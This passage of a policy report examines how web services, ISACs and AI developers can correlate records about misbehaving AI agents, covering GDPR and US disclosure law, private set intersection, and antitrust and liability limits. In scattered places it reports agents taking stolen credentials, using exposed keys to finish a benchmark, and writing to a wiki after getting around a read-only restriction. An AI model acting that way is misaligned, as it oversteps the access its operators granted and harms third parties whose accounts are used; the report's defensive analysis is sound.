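Many members of a sharing group receive reports but never send any, because reporting takes time and may reveal a breach, while receiving reports takes little effort. The missing reports limit correlation more than it first appears, because a central analyst can connect two services only if both have reported. If an agent has visited ten services and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, both services will have reported in an average of only 1.8 of the 45 possible pairs.

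Members can largely make up for this by searching their own logs whenever a report arrives. If the ten services decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is about 89%, and the other nine can then search for the same indicators. But if a service finds a match and doesn't report it, no other service learns of the link. ISACs could therefore ask every member to answer each urgent report with a sighting, giving a count of zero if it searched and found nothing. A sighting discloses much less than a full report, and software can send it.

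## Privacy limits, and matching records without handing them over

Even a short report about an agent can contain details of people who had nothing to do with the incident. For instance, a full list of the machines and accounts that agents used in July 2026 would have exposed the innocent owners of the relay and the staging account. An agent running on its user's computer connects from the user's home IP address, often while logged in to the user's email or shopping account. Its session log may contain private letters and passwords.

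In the first hours of an incident, a service may not know whether a visitor such as the forum user mlowe_dev is an agent or a person. So it should treat the visitor's records as a person's until it has good evidence otherwise.

### When EU law treats a record as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable living people. An AI agent has no rights under it, but a record of the agent's activity can be about its user, the owner of a stolen account, or someone the agent wrote to. An IP address that a company rents from a cloud provider may relate only to the company, in which case the GDPR does not cover it.

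The leading case on IP addresses began when Patrick Breyer challenged German state-run websites for storing visitors' addresses, according to CMS's *Are dynamic IP addresses personal data?* The addresses were dynamic, meaning they changed with each new connection, so the websites could not identify a visitor without help from the visitor's internet provider. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-582/14* (2016) held that such an address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's information. German law let operators seek that information through the authorities after a cyberattack, which is when a service is most likely to be tracing an agent.

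A second case, decided in September 2025, concerned pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and sent some of them to the auditing company Deloitte in coded form. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that such data is not necessarily personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people behind the codes. But the SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, since that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the findings also apply to the GDPR, because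 its definition of personal data is essentially the same.

A code host could use this ruling by replacing account names with random numbers before sending its records to a paste site. The records might then not be personal data for the paste site, but Garrigues' *Is pseudonymized data personal data?* stresses that the sender must still comply in full with data protection law. The paste site would also have a weaker case than Deloitte for treating the records as non-personal. Deloitte was valuing the effects of a bank's failure and did not need to know who wrote which comment, whereas a service that receives another's logs during an incident will compare them with its own to recognise somebody. Courts consider how much time and money identification would take, according to Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation*, and with a matching address and time it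 can take very little of either.

In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, treated coded data as personal if additional information could link it to someone, as SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reports. After the SRB ruling, the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 accepted that one dataset can be personal for one company and anonymous for another, which Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) calls a "relative" approach. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that consultation on the draft ran until 30 October.

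The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, has not yet changed any of this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data (Millendorf, *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament still had to settle its position before negotiations could start, and on 17 November netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned. An investigator in December 2026 should therefore work from the existing text and the two court rulings.

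### Legitimate interests, retention and transfers

Under the GDPR, a service needs a legal basis to process personal data. Consent is unrealistic here, since an intruder won't give it and the service may not know whom else to ask. The usual basis is Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the service or a third party, unless the rights and interests of the people concerned outweigh them. The inclusion of third parties matters because a warning often protects the service that receives it more than the one that sends it.

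Recital 49, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. It mentions emergency response teams, network operators and security companies. The owner of a small wiki is not obviously on that list but can still rely on Article 6(1)(f). Breyer's case also gives some support. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 19 October 2016, C-582/14, Breyer* explains that the German sites kept addresses after each visit to trace attacks. The court accepted that an operator may have a legitimate interest in this. But the case was about a site keeping its own records. Sending those records to other companies is a bigger intrusion, and the sender has to justify it separately.

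The GDPR also requires minimisation, so a service should process no more data than its purpose needs. If 12 log lines show an agent using a stolen key, sending the whole day's log is very hard to defend. Replacing names with codes also helps, and the EDPB considers that doing so makes it easier to rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis.

Retention is harder, because investigators want to keep records that privacy rules would require a service to delete. The GDPR sets no number of days, but the service needs a reason for how long it keeps each record. A good compromise is to copy the records related to the incident to a separate store, set a date for reviewing them, and let the rest of the log expire as usual. Only the people investigating the incident should have access to the copy.

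Sending personal data outside the EU requires a further safeguard. If DSEWiki's owner had wanted to send visitors' addresses to OpenAI in California, they would have needed to check whether an EU decision recognising adequate protection covered the recipient and, if not, sign standard contractual clauses, which few hobbyists have ready. According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* (2025), the EDPB's guidance covers the use of coded data in transfers to countries without adequate protection. It is often simpler for a site owner to ask the foreign company for its list of addresses and search the site's own records for them.

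### What US providers may disclose

The main US statute here is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It applies to companies that let the public send messages or store and process data, including email providers, many forums and most cloud hosts. It distinguishes the contents of a communication from other records about a customer, such as login times and addresses.

| | To another company | To a government body |
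|---|---|---|
| Contents | Forbidden unless an exception applies, such as consent | Forbidden without legal process or an exception, such as an emergency |
| Other customer records | Allowed | Forbidden without legal process or an exception |

Civic Source's *18 U.S.C. § 2702* reproduces the statute's ban on disclosing the contents of communications to "any person or entity", so a security team at another company has no special status. Section 2702(c)(6) lets a provider give other records to anyone except a governmental entity, including a rival company, although the provider's own privacy policy, a contract or a state privacy law may still prevent it.

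One exception particularly relevant to an attack lets a provider disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. Justia's *2002 US Code* (2002) already includes this exception, and Harvard's copy of the act shows a parallel one for other records. An email company whose servers an agent has broken into therefore has a reasonable case for showing the attack messages to the company behind the agent. An email company that only wants to help somebody else has a much weaker case, because the exception doesn't cover the recipient's property.

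The emergency exception is narrow. The current text on FindLaw lets a provider give the contents of communications to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An agent's interference with a hospital's systems might meet that test, but collecting access keys normally wouldn't. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act separately to deal with threat indicators.

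The act did not stop OpenAI from looking at its own tests in July, because the company was examining its own agents' work. It is less clear how the act applies to what paying customers send to a hosted model, and as a precaution a developer's lawyers will probably treat those prompts and answers as contents under the act.

### Four records under both sets of rules

| Record | GDPR | Stored Communications Act | Sensible way to share it |
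|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud address with an exact time | May be personal data; security is usually a sufficient reason to share it | A record, which another company may receive | Send it, with the port, to the owner of the address |
| Leaked access token | Personal data for anyone who can connect it with a person | Probably a record if the agent presented it at login, contents if it was in a stored private file | Send the token only to the company that issued it, and a hash to others |
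| Text of a forum post | Personal data if a person wrote it or it describes one | Contents, but public posting generally implies consent | Send a link and the distinctive phrase |
| Full session log | Almost certain to contain personal data, often about several people | Mostly contents if the provider stores it for a customer | Search it in-house and send a short extract |

The cloud IP address is the easiest of the four to share. Most people at the receiving company could not identify anyone from it, and the cloud provider that owns it needs it to find the customer. Home IP addresses need more care because they usually lead to one household.

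Sharing the token carries a legal risk and a practical one, because anyone who reads it may be able to use it. Testing whether it still works is also a bad idea, since the test may be unauthorised access. The company that issued the token can find its owner and cancel it without sharing or testing it.

In the SRB case, the court reasoned that an opinion relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking. That reasoning applies to a post that a user dictated to an agent, but not to one that an agent wrote on its own initiative, as the wiki agents did. Such a post could still be personal data if it names somebody. Being public does not exempt a post from the GDPR, although it does weaken any claim that the author expected privacy.

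When a complaint includes a searchable detail, the developer can usually search its own session logs and reply with a few lines from them. Sending the whole log may also give the complaining service unrelated private information, such as a stranger's tax return.

### Why hashing a list of addresses does not hide it

Two services could find common entries by hashing each entry on their lists and comparing the results, since identical entries produce identical hashes. Hashes are hard to reverse, but a service that can hash every possible entry could still recover the other service's list by checking which hashes match.

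Trying every possible input is easy for IPv4 addresses, the older and still very common kind. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so there are 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible addresses. At a billion guesses a second, the recipient can try them all in about 4.3 seconds, and a single good graphics card can go faster. Hashing also makes little difference in law, because the test considers how much time and money identification would take. A service should therefore treat a list of hashed addresses much like a list of addresses.

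Security engineers often protect hashes by adding random text, called a salt, before hashing. If each service uses its own salt, identical addresses no longer produce matching hashes. If both use the same salt, each can still guess addresses, hash them with that salt, and compare the results with the other's hashes. A secret key shared by the participants keeps outsiders from guessing this way, but the participants can still do it.

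A plain hash is a reasonable way to compare long random credentials. Trying all 10^72 or so possible Amazon secrets at a billion a second, for example, would take about 10^63 seconds. A plain hash is a poor way to compare account names, or passwords that people or AI models made up, because somebody can guess those from a list.

### Private set intersection, step by step

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties learn which entries their lists share and little else. In the invented case, the cloud service and the paste site both logged the address 203.0.113.80. In this example, each also has two other suspicious addresses on its list, and the cloud service wants to know which of its three are on the paste site's list.

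The services first agree on a prime number, here 107, and a public hash function that turns an address into a number. After each calculation, they keep only the remainder from dividing by 107. Each service also picks a secret exponent, here 3 for the cloud service and 5 for the paste site.

1. The cloud service hashes its addresses to 10, 25 and 61. It raises each number to the power of 3 and sends the results, 37, 3 and 34.
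2. The paste site raises these to the power of 5 and returns them in the same order as 39, 29 and 14.
3. The paste site hashes its own addresses to 10, 47 and 72. It raises each to the power of 5 and sends the results, 62, 30 and 38, in random order.
4. The cloud service raises these to the power of 3 and gets 39, 36 and 88.
5. The cloud service compares the two final lists. Only 39 appears in both, and it came first in the list that the paste site returned, so the match is the cloud service's first address.

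| Held by | Address | Hash | After one exponent | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 203.0.113.80 | 10 | 37 | 39 |
| Cloud service | 198.51.100.61 | 25 | 3 | 29 |
| Cloud service | 192.0.2.200 | 61 | 34 | 14 |
| Paste site | 203.0.113.80 | 10 | 62 | 39 |
| Paste site | 192.0.2.77 | 47 | 30 | 36 |
| Paste site | 198.51.100.9 | 72 | 38 | 88 |

The shared address gives the same final number whichever exponent is applied first, because (10^3)^5 and (10^5)^3 are both 10^15. The cloud service can't test guesses against the paste site's other entries by itself. It can work out that 192.0.2.77 hashes to 47, but it needs the paste site's secret exponent to turn 47 into 30. With a prime as small as 107, it could find that exponent by trial and error, so real systems use numbers so large that there is no known practical way to find it on ordinary computers.

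The paste site learns only how many entries the cloud service submitted, unless the cloud service shares the result. *Private Data Imputation* (2025) notes that standard methods reveal the size of a list or an upper limit on it. A service can add dummy entries to hide the exact size of its list.

### Running times and data volumes

Matching records between two services takes little bandwidth or computation. If each service has 50,000 entries and each masked number takes 32 bytes, the three lists they exchange total about 4.8 MB. Together, the services would do 200,000 exponentiations, which ordinary servers can finish in well under a minute.

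Finding an address that appears at several companies out of dozens is much harder. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports the most relevant test, which used real network logs from CANARIE, a Canadian organisation that connects more than 700 research and educational institutions. The aim was to find outside addresses that had contacted at least three institutions within an hour, without revealing the other addresses.

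In the simpler version, the institutions share a secret key that the central computer, called the aggregator, does not have. For each address, the key and the address together define a curve. Each institution that saw the address calculates its own point on that curve and sends the point to the aggregator. Every curve passes through zero at the same position, and any three points are enough to reconstruct it, but two reveal nothing. The aggregator tries points from different institutions in groups of three. When the curve through a group's points passes through zero at that position, the aggregator tells those institutions which of their entries matched, without ever seeing the address.

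The logs covered 54 institutions in the first week of November 2023. On average, 33 institutions took part in each hourly run, and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. The aggregator needed 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds at worst, on a server with 80 processor cores. According to Arpaci and colleagues, the best earlier method would have taken several days. The 170 seconds cover only the aggregator's search for matches. The institutions also have to calculate their points, which became the slower stage in the team's tests.

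The amount of data exchanged can become a problem when more parties take part. *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (2025) describes a protocol for finding entries that all the parties share. With 15 parties and about a million entries each, an older protocol exchanged roughly 98 GB. The paper's protocol cut communication by 97.8%, which implies about 2 GB. A cloud company could easily send that much, but the owner of a small paste site might not want to.

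The Canadian test was a trial on threat data, not a live service. CANARIE already uses the three-institution rule to look for attacks, but participants send it their logs in readable form. Research on matching threat data privately goes back at least to *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014). No published trial seems to have tested private matching on AI agents' records from independent web services. Participants in Lantern, the child-safety programme, share their signals directly instead of matching them privately.

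An hourly run would have been useful in July, when the attack went on for days. It would be too slow to stop an agent whose sandbox lasts ten minutes, although the match could still help investigators afterwards.

### What private matching leaves unsolved

Private set intersection normally finds only exact matches, and measurements of behaviour seldom match exactly. If one website measures a gap of 9.5 milliseconds between key presses and another measures 10, the two entries won't match. Rounding to the nearest 5 milliseconds would make them match, but it would also turn gaps of 7.4 and 7.6 into 5 and 10. Identifiers also need a consistent format, because a web address with a final slash won't match the same address without one. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) is part of the research on approximate matching. Such methods could compare typing speeds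 privately, but a match on typing speed would still be weak evidence.

A participant can also submit guesses. A company curious about a university could enter all 65,536 addresses in one of the university's blocks and learn which had visited the other service. Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that this problem remains even in protocols that protect against participants who break the rules. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) proposes using a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that can commit a party to a list in advance. This would make the list harder to change later, but a company could still commit to a list of guesses. Limits on list length and spot checks of the underlying logs would be more useful against guessing, though neither would expose a participant that left out the entries pointing to its own agents.

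Matches can be sensitive. If one service is a forum for people with a serious illness, the other service learns from a match that somebody on its list has visited that forum. The 2014 paper describes a version that reveals only the number of matches. Two services could run that first and stop if the count is zero. They should not repeat it freely, because a service that removes one entry and sees the count fall by one knows that entry was a match. *Private Data Imputation* describes a stricter variant in which neither side learns the matches and the protocol passes them, still hidden, to a further calculation. That calculation could, for example, reveal only whether the services have more than ten entries in common.

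The cryptography doesn't supply a legal basis either. Hashing and masking addresses is still processing, and the addresses remain personal data for the service that collected them. After the SRB ruling, that service can't avoid telling users about the disclosure by arguing that the recipient sees only meaningless numbers. Its privacy notice should mention in advance that it may compare security records with other companies. Under US law, masking private messages may not make it lawful for a provider to match them, since a successful match reveals what one of the messages contained.

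### Using a trusted intermediary

The services could instead send their records to someone they all trust, such as an ISAC, and let its analysts look for matches. An analyst can see that two slightly different phrases come from the same source, which private matching would miss, or that a supposed match is only a search engine's crawler, which private matching would report as a match. But the intermediary sees every service's records, and anyone who breaks into it gets them all.

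| Arrangement | Who sees entries that did not match | Approximate matches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in readable form to an intermediary | The intermediary | Yes, with human judgement | One place to steal or misuse everything |
| Private matching between two services | Nobody except their owner | Only with special methods | Guessed entries |
| Private matching through an aggregator | Nobody except their owner, if the aggregator and participants do not collude | Only with special methods | The services must trust the aggregator not to collude |

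CANARIE's current programme uses the first arrangement, with 106 institutions. Arpaci and colleagues report that this arrangement is also common among companies that outsource their security monitoring, and that institutions hesitate to send complete logs. Their simpler protocol would let CANARIE remain the aggregator without reading the addresses. A second version spreads the secret among several key holders and stays secure as long as at least one of them doesn't collude with the aggregator. However, it made the institutions' own calculations roughly ten times slower.

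In the United States, the disclosure rules depend on who runs the intermediary. A provider may give customer records to a private ISAC under the same rule that lets it give them to another company. A government centre would be a governmental entity, so the provider would need an exception or legal process to give it the records. In the EU, the participants would need a contract specifying what the intermediary may do with the data and when it must delete it.

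A mix of these methods seems best for a single incident. Services can compare hashes of long random keys directly, use private matching for addresses and account names, and give a trusted analyst a few short extracts of text. A small site with 30 suspicious entries will probably do better with the analyst than with any protocol, because nobody there is likely to have time to install one.

### The objection that tracing agents means tracing people

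Civil-liberties advocates can fairly object that software that traces an agent across ten websites can also trace a person across them without modification. Breyer objected even to single websites storing visitors' IP addresses, before anybody proposed comparing them. Software built to trace agents could expose people who depend on anonymity, such as a journalist's source or someone hiding from a violent partner. The identifiers that some agents attach to their requests raise a similar worry about the agents' users.

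Keeping websites' logs separate is part of what protects people's privacy, because connecting them creates information that no single site had. The objection to connecting them therefore mostly remains, even though websites already keep these logs and courts accept security as a reason for doing so.

A better reply is that investigators can compare only records they already have reason to suspect. If one company checks 14 stolen credentials against another's list, neither learns anything about ordinary visitors. Private matching strengthens this reply because it keeps the unmatched entries hidden. But if matching is easy and seems harmless, companies may be tempted to compare all their traffic all the time, which could make the privacy problem worse.

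How much the Canadian rule reveals about ordinary people depends on where it is used. Few outsiders have a reason to start connections to the internal machines of three universities within an hour, so the rule singles out unusual visitors. On the public web, an ordinary person may visit three participating sites in that time. The same protocol with the same threshold, working as designed, would then reveal a large share of the population's browsing.

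Defenders of tracing also point out that agents harm people's privacy. The July agents took credentials, and agents exposed one person's access key in a public log at Vanderbilt University. If services find the traces quickly, they can warn the people affected. This is a good reason to compare records during an incident, but a much weaker reason to build a permanent system, because most of the people whose visits it compared would never have been at risk from the agents.

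Companies could meet much of the objection by requiring a named incident before each comparison, setting a date for deleting the results and letting an outside auditor see which lists they compared. They could also agree not to use the results for advertising or unrelated investigations, but that agreement would work only if it were enforced, and a court order or a new law could override it. Deleting the records when the incident is over is the only safeguard that neither could undo. Investigators will often be reluctant to do this because old records may help them recognise the next agent.

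## Antitrust and liability limits on sharing between competitors

Companies that could trace an agent together are often competitors. In the invented case, the code host and the cloud service might each sell a coding agent. Competition law then limits what they may tell each other, even if the records contain no personal data. It gives them a lot of freedom to exchange indicators, but much less to discuss customers or agree on whom to block.

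### When an exchange becomes unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", comparing the state of competition with and without the agreement. An exchange can be unlawful if it helps companies carry out a price-fixing deal or, even without such a deal, if knowing one another's figures makes it easier for them to raise prices or cut output, quality or innovation.

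Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, as well as "concerted practices", which are coordination that falls short of an agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough to establish a concerted practice. Courts presume that a company takes a rival's plans into account if it learns of them and stays in the market. An exchange that restricts competition may still be lawful if the companies prove that it brings benefits that consumers share and that the restriction is indispensable to those benefits. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages voluntary exchange of indicators but does not exempt it from competition law.

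Sharing a technical indicator is usually safe under both laws because it doesn't help a competitor decide what to charge or build. A rival learns almost nothing about a developer's business from confirmation that paste x7Kd2 passed through one of the developer's sessions. But if the developer adds that the session belonged to an airline spending $80,000 a month, the rival learns of a customer worth approaching and roughly what to bid. Both facts may be in the same account record, so a company that sends the whole record can accidentally share commercial information along with the security data.

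### The 2014 statement and the guidelines behind it

The *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in April 2014, applies the rule of reason to the sharing of threat information. The agencies would consider the purpose of the exchange, the nature of the information and the likely effect on competition. They expected the purpose almost always to be protecting networks. Their examples of technical information included file hashes, malicious web addresses and the source address of an attack. They concluded that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

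The main precedent was a letter that the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that wanted energy companies to share security information, possibly including real-time reports of attacks. The Department raised no objection because the institute would limit the exchange to security information and ban discussion of prices, purchasing and future products. As of 2014, this was the only cybersecurity arrangement the Department had been asked to review.

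The FTC and DOJ policy statement provides neither liability protection nor a safe harbour, as the law firm Venable pointed out in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014). Private plaintiffs can bring antitrust suits for triple damages, and the two agencies' view of the law does not bind them.

Neither agency appears to have withdrawn the 2014 statement, and the law firm Pillsbury still cites the agencies' position on technical threat information. But the statement quotes at length from the agencies' 2000 guidelines on competitor collaboration, which they withdrew in December 2024. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, the agencies said those guidelines no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets. In 2023, they had also withdrawn a health care document that the statement cites. The court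 decisions and the statute have not changed, so the 2014 conclusion is probably still right, though less agency guidance now supports it.

In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance (DOJ and FTC, 2026). In the request, they acknowledged that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance in an important area. The FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible subjects. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement by early December.

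### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies better than the statement does because courts have to apply it. It covers companies that share indicators with one another or with the federal government.

| Provision | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threat indicator | Covers information necessary to describe or identify such things as malicious scanning, a way past a security control, a vulnerability, the harm done, or another attribute of a threat | Other laws may forbid disclosing an attribute in the last category |
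| Antitrust exemption | Lets private companies exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another investigate or stop a threat | Does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans |
| Liability protection | Requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving indicators | Applies only if the company followed the Act |
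| Personal information | Requires the sender to remove what it knows to be personal information not directly related to the threat | A company may use software for this instead of reviewing each indicator |

The web address of the kestrel41 storage account would qualify as an indicator if agents had used the account to hold stolen files. The sender could keep the account name, which is directly related to the threat, but would have to remove an innocent owner's name if it was not needed to find the account. The Act creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one. It also has no effect on Article 101 or the GDPR, so a US company that sends the same indicator to a European competitor needs to assess the sharing separately under those laws.

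### Two lapses and a deadline on 11 December

The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, and it has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Extended |
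| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Extended |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended by a stopgap funding law |

*Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the latest extension, which meant the Act was still in force on 5 December, with six days left. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years and the Senate version would not. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

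If the Act expires, it will still protect sharing that took place while it was in force. Companies that share during a gap have to rely on ordinary law unless Congress makes the renewal retroactive, as one Senate bill proposed during the first lapse. Companies should record the time of every exchange, because in an incident that began on 10 December, the Act could protect one message but not another sent two days later.

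### Whether a misbehaving agent is a "cybersecurity threat"

Information counts as an indicator only if it concerns a cybersecurity threat. The Act defines such a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition doesn't mention a human attacker, so an agent's use of stolen credentials to finish a benchmark should qualify even if nobody intended the agent to use them.

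A lawyer could still argue about the words "effort" and "malicious." "Effort" may suggest a purpose, which is hard to establish for an agent. "Malicious" qualifies some kinds of indicator, including scanning, but not ways past a security control or other attributes of a threat. A company describing an agent with no hostile operator should rely on these last two kinds.

The definition excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service or licence. The table applies the definition to several kinds of conduct, but no court seems to have ruled on any of them when committed by an AI agent.

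| What the agent did | Within the Act? |
|---|---|
| Entered a private system with a stolen credential | Yes |
| Sent enough requests to slow down a public site | Probably, because it affected availability |
| Used a stranger's exposed key to query public data | Probably, although the data was not secret |
| Left notes on a wiki that anyone may edit | Doubtful |
| Ignored a shopping site's ban on bots, and did nothing else | No |

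The wiki incident is the hardest of these. DSEWiki's software accepted the edits, so its owner might struggle to show that the agents had got past any control. OpenAI would have had a better argument, because it had meant the agents only to read the web, not write to it, and they got around that restriction. The same wiki post could then be an indicator of a threat to OpenAI's systems but not clearly of a threat to the wiki.

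The exemption also requires a cybersecurity purpose. Two AI developers that compare stolen credentials during an attack have such a purpose, but if they meet a month later to discuss why their models keep looking for message boards, they may be doing safety research that the Act does not cover. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group for companies to share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the current definitions could cover much of what AI needs but would benefit from an update. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, defines the purpose more broadly to include evaluating, testing and analysing AI security risks.

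### Customers, boycotts and closed groups

Developers are the companies most likely to reveal too much, because they can connect a session to a paying account. Usage volumes are also sensitive. If three developers each report how many agent sessions they ran on the day of an incident, they have exchanged recent output figures, which they could use to estimate market shares. FDD (2026), a policy brief on the copying of AI models, says developers are cautious about cooperating because they might have to share large amounts of user data or information used to set prices. An investigator rarely needs either, and usually needs to know only whether a particular string appears in a developer's logs, which the developer can answer with a yes or no.

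A joint decision to block one company's agents is riskier than any exchange of indicators. Suppose the code host and the cloud service agree to refuse every agent from a rival after one of those agents used a stolen key. They may sincerely want to protect their users, but they would also be shutting a competitor out of two places where its customers work. US courts don't automatically condemn every such boycott, but they are much more likely to do so when the group has market power or controls something the rival needs. The 2015 Act would not protect them, because its exemption expressly leaves boycotts unlawful.

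Each company can still block the agents on its own, even if both do so within an hour of receiving the same warning. The warning should contain the evidence and leave the response to the recipient. Blocking the key or the staging account is easier to justify than blocking a company, because it stops the agent without affecting the rival's other customers.

Keeping small competitors out of a sharing group can also create antitrust risk. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative whose rules let members make it harder for their competitors to join. A group of large AI developers could face a similar complaint if it gave its members early warning of attacks but excluded a start-up that needed the same warning. A ProMarket article makes a similar argument about a private AI security alliance of large companies, which it says risks violating Section 1 of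 the Sherman Act. The risk depends on what the members do. Refusing an applicant that leaks confidential reports is defensible, but a fee that only the largest companies can afford would be harder to justify.

### Practical safeguards

The 2014 statement includes safeguards in the legal analysis because they make an exchange less likely to help companies coordinate prices. Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014) similarly advises that competitors can share real threat information if they limit the exchange of competitively sensitive information. For an agent incident, the most useful safeguard is a short form with fields for the indicator, the time, how the sender observed it, a confidence value and an expiry date. It should have no field for a customer's name, spending or total usage. Such details usually get in through a free-text box, so somebody should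 read it before the form is sent.

Delay and aggregation are standard ways to make commercial figures safer to share, but they don't suit all information. A sharing body could publish its members' combined number of incidents per quarter without revealing any one company's volume. However, an address involved in an incident would be useless if shared three months late. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed settlement terms with RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. The terms would require the non-public data used to train RealPage's models to be at least a year old. That requirement addressed a concern about prices, and no similar concern applies to sharing a stolen key.

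Lawyers should approve the form and a list of permitted recipients before an incident, then join any call where competitors discuss more than the form contains. The group should publish its membership criteria and apply them to everyone, with a cheaper tier for small services. Its rules should state that each member decides separately whether to block, and each member should keep a short note of its reasons. A group that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter like the one from 2000. The review takes too long for a live incident but would work for a standing programme.

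### Liability outside antitrust

Even a company with no antitrust problem may hesitate to share information because of other legal risks. Its customers may sue for breach of confidentiality, or shareholders may ask why it told a rival about a security breach before telling them. A company that names the wrong operator could face a defamation claim. The 2015 Act addresses some of these risks, but it protects only the sharing of indicators and doesn't cover the conduct that made sharing necessary. If OpenAI's customers sued over its test environment, the company couldn't defend itself by showing that it had sent Hugging Face a list of credentials. A detailed account of what went wrong may also become evidence in such a case, so there is good reason to send the indicators first.

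The dispute over ANCHOR-CI, the new council for infrastructure operators, is about discussions with the government. Health-ISAC has criticised the council for lacking the liability protections of its predecessor, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC, which dated from 2006, in March 2025. "Liability protections" is a loose description, because CIPAC's main legal advantage was an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires groups advising the government to hold open meetings and publish their records. CIPAC let companies discuss weaknesses with officials in private, but it did not give them general immunity from lawsuits or antitrust law.

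Losing that privacy would matter to an operator that wanted to explain to officials and competitors how an agent got through its defences. It matters less for correlation, because two services can compare indicators under the 2015 Act without a council. Antitrust immunity alone would therefore do little for an operator that wants the old protection back, and a long renewal of the Act would not restore private meetings.

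### Whether antitrust fear is overstated

The fear of antitrust liability for sharing technical indicators is mostly overstated. The antitrust agencies have viewed such sharing favourably since 2000, the 2015 Act added an exemption, and Daniel told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing while the Act's future was in doubt. Miller makes a similar case for AI safety more broadly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that developers have more room to work together than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. They were considering whether rivals may agree to slow the release of new capabilities, which is a harder question than whether they may share indicators.

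But a company may delay sharing because of a legal risk that turns out to be small. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg story about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were sharing information about attempts to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum, where all three are members, but were unsure how much the law allowed them to share. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Daniel's account supports part of this, since he thought the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

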